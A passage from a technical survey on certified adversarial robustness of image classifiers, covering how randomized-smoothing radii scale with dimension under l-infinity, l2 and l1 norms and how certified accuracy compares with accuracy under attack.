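where γ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes and Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". For l-infinity, the exponent of d is 1, so the standard deviation must grow in proportion to ε√d. At 4/255 this product is 6.1, about six times the pixel range, before the constant and the factor for the gap. For l2 the exponent would be zero and the number of pixels would drop out.

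*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that no noise that is independent at each pixel value makes the certified lp radius shrink more slowly with the dimension d than Gaussian noise does, even for p > 2. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that if a method uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, the largest useful lp radius shrinks in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for l-infinity.

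These theorems limit what a vote can prove. They do not rule out networks that are robust to l-infinity changes, or certificates that use more information about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one attempt at such a certificate, double sampling, which collects votes under a second noise distribution. The theorems describe how the radius changes with dimension, but they do not set an exact maximum for an input of 150,528 values, which also depends on the constants in the bounds.

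Dimension has also been a concern for l2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a bound on the l2 radius for any continuous, symmetric noise:

$$r < \frac{5}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Psi^{-1}(\cdot)$$

Here Ψ⁻¹ gives the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, and its √d cancels the factor 1/√d in the bound. The bound is therefore roughly 5σ at any image size, so l2 certificates don't have to shrink on larger images. The problem for Gaussian noise in l2 is how much noise the classifier can tolerate.

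### Certified l1 robustness

For l1, noise spread uniformly between −λ and λ on each pixel value works better than Gaussian noise. A change δ shifts the cube from which the noisy copies come, and the part of the old cube outside the new one is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume. The top class can therefore lose at most that share of the votes and keeps its majority as long as

$$\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda\big(p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

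*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* used uniform noise to set records for certified l1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to a table in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), uniform noise certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an l1 radius of 1, compared with 38.8% for the best earlier method, which used Laplace noise. At radius 3, the figures were 29.2% and 7.1%.

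The l2 certificates also give lower bounds on certified l1 accuracy on ImageNet, because the l2 norm of a change is never larger than its l1 norm. A certificate for l2 radius R therefore covers every change with an l1 norm of at most R. Carlini and colleagues did not target l1, but their classifiers have at least 71.1%, 54.3% and 29.5% certified accuracy at l1 radii of 0.5, 1 and 2.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both datasets and certification nearly ten times as fast. The method calculates how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, so it needs fewer sampled copies.

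All these l1 radii are much smaller than the radii of 75 and 255 used in attack-based tests. The ImageNet results in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* stop at a radius of 4, which lets an attacker move four pixel values across their full range. Uniform noise cannot easily certify the larger radii, because p_A is at most 1 and the certified radius is therefore at most λ. A radius of 75 would need noise that can shift pixel values by up to 75 times their full range.

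### Certified and attack-based accuracy

For a given network and radius, the two kinds of measurement lie on opposite sides of the true value:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The first inequality holds with the stated confidence, and both are subject to sampling error. Ranking models by either number would conflate a guaranteed minimum with a possible maximum.

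At an l2 radius of 2, for example, the smoothed ResNet-50 of Salman, Yang and colleagues has 27% certified accuracy and 40% clean accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is between 27% and 40%. The l2-trained ResNet-50 from the 2019 library has 40.5% accuracy under attack at the same radius, so its true robust accuracy is at most 40.5%. These figures do not establish which network is more robust, although a combined ranking would put the library's model 13 points ahead. A comparison is conclusive only when one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack. The library's l-infinity ResNet-50 has 17.7% accuracy under l2 attack at radius 2, below the smoothed network's certified 27%, so the smoothed network is more robust at that radius.

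The certified radius can be much smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that no change of any size can fool, although its certified radius at one input is almost zero. For linear classifiers, the certified radius is exact. ImageNet networks lie between these extremes, and attacks on a smoothed one fooled it on some images with changes 1.5 times the size of the certified radius.

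Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are even harder to compare when they are measured at different radii. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, which covers l-infinity changes of only 0.33/255. AdvXL's similar figure of 71.0% is its accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, twelve times as large. At an l2 radius of 2, AdvXL has 70.4% accuracy under attack, while Carlini and colleagues' diffusion method has a certified accuracy of 29.5% and cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 60.0%. Nobody has proved that AdvXL is more robust at this radius, but it probably is, because AutoAttack's estimates for adversarially trained networks have usually been close to their true robust accuracy.
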